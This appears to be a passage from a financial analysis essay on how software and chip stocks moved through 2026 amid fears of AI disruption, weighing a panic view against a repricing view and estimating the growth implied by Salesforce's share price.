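Software shares recovered much sooner than the newspaper and tobacco comparisons suggested. They stopped falling in April and reached new highs for the year by early October. Many analysts decided February's fears had been overblown. Prices then slipped again. By late November, Intuit had lost more than half its value since New Year, while shares in the security-software company Palo Alto Networks had nearly doubled.

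### Selling software to buy chips

In late May, professional investors were still moving money out of software. *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman report of 22 May on $9 trillion of shareholdings. Hedge funds had a smaller share of their stock holdings in software than at any time since 2019. Excluding Microsoft, mutual funds held less software relative to the market than at any time since 2012. Both kinds of fund had also cut their holdings of Microsoft and were buying chip stocks.

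The holdings date from the start of the second quarter, so the funds had made their deepest cuts less than two weeks before software stocks reached their low. Those cuts partly met Snider's condition that fewer investors hold the shares, and they left fewer sellers to keep prices down.

On 22 May, software stocks were down 14% for the year and chip stocks were up 38%. Six months later, both groups were slightly below where they had started the year. An investor who sold software stocks in May to buy chip stocks would have lost about 28% on the chip stocks and missed a gain of about 15% on the software stocks.

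Software stocks began to recover in early July. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days as investors hunted new winners* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an index of chip stocks fell 12% in two trading days as investors looked for new winners and bought software. From July to September, the S&P 500 software and services index had its best quarter since the spring of 2020. On 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). Good results, partnerships with AI companies and rising spending on security had helped.

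*Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that IGV, an exchange-traded software fund, rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October. A television presenter said software shares had risen over 50%, which is about right for IGV when measured from its low on 10 April. Both figures make the recovery sound bigger than it was, because a fund that loses 30% has to gain 43% to get back to where it began. In October, IGV was only 5% up for the year and slightly down over twelve months.

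Ehsan thought investors were mostly paying more for similar profits, and warned that one weak season of company forecasts could undo the gain. That is right about the larger part of the rise. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for software companies' earnings growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, which makes the expected earnings about 6% higher. The automatic rise in forward earnings as time passes would add another 7% to 9% over six months. Together these explain a gain of about 15%. The price-to-earnings multiple must have risen by more than 20% to account for the rest. (The forecasts are for the S&P index and the price is IGV's, so the split is rough.)

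### The slump that began with chips

The weak season began almost immediately, but chip stocks fell most. cash's *Hedgefonds bauen Tech-Positionen im Eiltempo ab* reported that hedge funds cut their technology holdings by a larger proportion in the five trading days to 15 October than in any other five-day period since Goldman's data began in 2016. NDTV Profit's *Hedge Funds Are Reversing Their AI Bets* reported that chip stocks lost 15.6% in October, while the S&P 500 lost less than 1%.

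On 5 November the technology sector of the S&P 500 fell 7.3%, its biggest one-day drop in over six years. Democrats had done well in the midterm elections, and investors feared that spending on data centres would slow, according to CNA (2026). The sector fell another 7.1% on 20 November. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia lost 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November.

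Software fell less than chips. One possible reason is that slower building of data centres hurts chipmakers directly but could mildly help software companies by giving them more time to adapt. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told reporters in October that the real test for software might come in the second half of 2027, when additional data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

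Investors had also begun to worry about the AI companies themselves. The fund manager Dan Niles said in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were in a price war and that their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion in the second quarter to about $8.4 billion in the third.

### The fall of 17 November

On 17 November, in the middle of the slump, Salesforce fell 9.5%, ServiceNow 6.6% and Workday 5.8%, and IGV lost 3.3%. During the day the fund touched its lowest level in more than three months, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026). At that point it had lost all its gain for the year.

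Kiplinger's *Dow Dives 848 Points as NSA Outage Wrecks Tech* linked the sell-off to a run of technical failures. CNN had reported that the secret internal network of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was down. The aviation regulator had grounded all US flights the previous Friday, and several big banks had suffered outages on the Monday. *Salesforce Aktie* reported that some investors feared software companies might be especially vulnerable to misuse of AI, and 25 of 28 larger systems-software stocks fell that day.

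That could explain why so many software shares fell, but not why Salesforce fell most. Its customer database had no obvious connection to grounded aircraft. The security company Zscaler was down only 2.2% in early trading, and Microsoft, whose products run on a large share of the world's office computers, was down 1.2%.

*Salesforce Aktie* also mentions fund managers who sold software shares to raise money for Anthropic's public offering, two days before trading began. This can explain why they sold software shares in particular, since a manager who wants to own Anthropic may well start by selling the companies it threatens. It also implies that the shares should have recovered after the offering, but Salesforce was even lower on 26 November. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the whole technology sector plunged on 20 November.

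finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 17* (2026) blamed security worries together with renewed fear that AI would replace software. No new evidence about replacement had come out that day. Investors seem to have kept the idea at the back of their minds since February, and any shock could bring it forward.

### What an average hides

By 26 November the S&P 500's software sub-index was slightly down for the year. هيربرت (2026) is the source for most of the underlying changes in the table. ServiceNow's figure is from *Salesforce Aktie* and runs to 20 November.

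| Company | Main product | Share price since New Year |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security software | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Security software | +72% |
| Salesforce | Customer records | Down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design and document software | Down more than 30% |
| ServiceNow | IT support and internal requests | −43% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

An investor who put equal amounts into these six companies in January would have roughly broken even, although every one of the stocks had moved far from its January price. Intuit would have to gain 138% to return to its January price.

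A few big winners can keep an index flat while most of its companies fall. If a fifth of the companies in an equally weighted index double in value and the rest fall by 25%, the index doesn't move. Microsoft has an even larger effect on the S&P index because it makes up about half of it. Its shares were among those investors sold early in the year, but they recovered as investors came to see AI as an opportunity for a company with so many customers and sources of revenue.

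Software stocks also recovered at different times, which the average doesn't show. IGV bottomed in April, but Salesforce was still far below its New Year price in late June. Its price rose nearly 30% from then to mid-November, which implies a June price of about $150, some 43% below New Year. Its shareholders had therefore seen no lasting recovery in the ten weeks after the fund began to rise.

### The case for panic

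In August, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Henriques (2026) made the fullest argument that investors panicked, in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*. They accept that AI agents threaten many technology companies, but argue that investors failed to separate the strong companies from the weak ones. They name Salesforce, IBM and the travel company Booking as businesses that will gain from AI but whose shares fell.

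On Salesforce, they expect AI models to become a commodity and the customer database to keep its value, the reverse of what pessimists expect. Several companies sell similar models, they argue, while nobody else has a customer's sales history. An agent trying to close a deal still has to look up the buyer, record the conversation and store the contract somewhere. They also point to Agentforce, whose annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch.

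Several strategists made a milder version of the same argument in November. Ben Preston of Orbis Investments said that some software companies faced real disruption, while others had private data, long customer relationships and expertise that AI could not easily copy. Marija Veitmane of State Street, a bank that holds securities for large investors, said it was far too simple to think that nobody will need software companies. State Street's records showed that institutions had been adding to their software holdings and selling chip stocks in the preceding weeks.

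If investors sold indiscriminately, shares of companies with very different prospects should have fallen together and then diverged as buyers looked more closely. Security companies' shares roughly followed this pattern. They fell in February when Anthropic released a tool for finding flaws in code, although checking code is only a small part of protecting a company's systems. Nine months later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the best performers in the industry.

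Even in CrowdStrike's case, investors learned new information after the February selling. هيربرت reports that AI-driven break-ins and data leaks had become a leading concern for governments and investors. On 3 December the US government warned of a "significant threat" to internet security that AI companies had discovered, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026). Investors who sold CrowdStrike in February could not have known how much demand would follow, but they do seem to have misjudged whether AI would raise or lower it.

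Salesforce's fall is harder to explain as panic. The stock was down about 20% for the year when Henriques and his co-authors called the market's diagnosis faulty, and it closed on 3 December down 31%. By then investors had had ten months and several sets of results to calm down, though they may still be wrong.

The argument about data also fits the price changes poorly. Intuit holds years of its customers' accounts and tax records, yet it has the biggest loss in the table. Its shares fell 12% on 26 August, the day the essay appeared, because fears had spread from TurboTax, its tax-return program, to QuickBooks, its bookkeeping program, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*. If investors were rewarding companies for holding data that is hard to move, they did so very unevenly. The shares that rose most were in companies that sell protection against AI, and customers need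 more of that protection as AI improves.

### The case for a repricing

The opposing view is that investors had good reason to mark down application software. Lichtenberg argued in May that the funds' selling was "not panic". Frightened investors usually reduce all their bets, but hedge funds were still willing to take risks outside software. Their net leverage, which measures how far their bets on rising prices exceed their bets on falling ones, was higher than it had been for 85% of the previous five years.

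Lichtenberg also made a point that optimists tend to overlook, that a software company can survive comfortably and still deserve a much lower share price than it had in 2025. Most defences of software say that the established companies will survive because of their contracts, their data and the trouble of switching. Those advantages don't guarantee that customers will accept higher prices per seat, or that investors will again pay 20 times a company's yearly revenue. Big customers were already renegotiating contracts and asking to pay for results.

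On this view, application companies will stay cheap after the fear passes and other kinds of software will lead any rebound. The November figures look much like this. Peter Callahan, a technology specialist at Goldman, described investors in early October as turning to security, data infrastructure and companies that help businesses adopt AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Trade Broadens Beyond Semiconductors As Investors Seek New Winners*. Tradingcenter.it's *Wall Street, Nasdaq +0,34% e Dow −0,20% alla chiusura* (2026) reported that Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose strongly on 3 December, while Salesforce was falling after its forecast.

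But shares of companies in the right category could still fall. Two days earlier, the security companies Rubrik and Okta had dropped 13% and 5% because of disappointing forecasts, even though their results beat analysts' expectations, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

The repricing view does not easily explain the size of the swings. Salesforce shares fell from about $265 at New Year to $150 in late June, rose roughly 40% to about $212 in late August, and fell again to $183 on 3 December. Nothing known about the company's business improved by nearly 40% between June and August, so at least one of those two prices was probably far from what the company was worth. If the August price was closer, investors who sold in June overreacted.

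Microsoft is awkward for this view as well. The funds cut it along with the rest, and then it recovered. Nor did the supposedly deliberate switch into chips turn out to be far-sighted. (Lichtenberg had warned that the chip boom might itself be running partly on a story.)

On balance, the price record supports the panic view for security companies and Microsoft, and the repricing view for Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit. Investors have stuck with the lower prices of those three, but that doesn't show the prices are correct. Companies had not regained much confidence either. Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays said software companies were still selling few new shares, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌* (2026).

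### How gloomy is Salesforce's price?

A more direct way to look for an overreaction is to ask how much growth a share price implies. In early December, Salesforce's forward P/E was roughly half of ServiceNow's, according to finanzen.at's *Salesforce Beat Earnings. Wall Street Still Isn't Buying It* (2026). Mint reported that Salesforce expected adjusted earnings of about 17.30 dollars a share for the year to January 2027, so at 183 dollars the shares cost slightly less than 11 times those earnings. Adjusted earnings leave out costs such as paying staff in shares. In the latest quarter, net income was about 60% of the adjusted figure. At that ratio, the shares cost about 18 times net income.

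If shareholders could take out all of that net income and wanted a return of 9% a year, a price of 18 times next year's payment would imply growth of about 3.5% a year forever, because the return would have to exceed the growth rate by about 5.5 points. The price would also fit growth of 8% a year for ten years, followed by roughly none.

Salesforce's revenue has been growing by about 8% a year, excluding Informatica. Both assumptions are therefore pessimistic, but neither implies that the company is doomed. If earnings per share had stayed constant all year, January's price would imply perpetual growth of about 5%, and late June's about 2%. Reasonable people could disagree over that whole range, as professional analysts do. In mid-November, 56 analysts' price targets ranged from $165 to $475 and averaged about $287.

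### Why the rebound settles little

A share price depends on how likely investors think different outcomes are, so it can fall and recover without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a software company is worth 100 dollars a share if AI does it little harm and 40 dollars if AI ruins its growth. Investors who see a 30% chance of ruin will pay 82 dollars. If they lower that estimate to 15% after better news, they will pay 91 dollars, or 11% more. The earlier price of 82 dollars was still fair given what they knew at the time.

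The same example suggests that April's prices were too low for the sector as a whole. IGV's 30% loss would mean even odds of ruin, while its October price, excluding the roughly 15% that came from higher expected earnings, would mean odds of about one in seven. Investors had seen good results and some new partnerships by then, but those mostly concern the next year or two and hardly justify such a large change in expectations for the 2040s. The exact odds depend on the example's invented values, and the October price could equally have been too high, but it is hard to see how both prices could have been right.

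A rebound in an index is even weaker evidence. October's high showed that software shares had recovered as a group, but that was little comfort to Intuit shareholders. finanzen.at's *The Technology Sector Did Something Witnessed Only 8 Times in 10 Years* (2026) notes that a fund tracking the technology sector reached new highs after each of its earlier very bad days, in March 2020, April 2025 and June 2026. A sector can reach new highs partly because new winners replace old ones, and the displaced companies don't share in the gain.

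Falling share prices also prove little about disruption. A popular fund of chip stocks lost more than 40% between June and late November, according to Masoni in *Achetez des puces à vos risques et périls*, but hardly anyone concluded that chips would soon be obsolete. Investors were worried about elections, export rules and the cost of data centres. Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank said investors now saw chipmakers the way they had seen software companies six to nine months earlier.

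Part of the fall in Salesforce's multiple since New Year may have nothing to do with whether AI agents need seats, because interest rates also rose and valuations fell across the technology sector. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.11% on 17 November, and Callahan had already named higher yields as one reason Nasdaq valuations had shrunk by about 20% during the year. In the earlier model of a high-growth stock, a rise of half a percentage point in the required return is enough to lower the valuation by 20%. By early November the whole technology sector traded at 17.1 times forward earnings, down from more than 32 in October 2025, and was cheaper than the S&P 500 for the first time since 2017.
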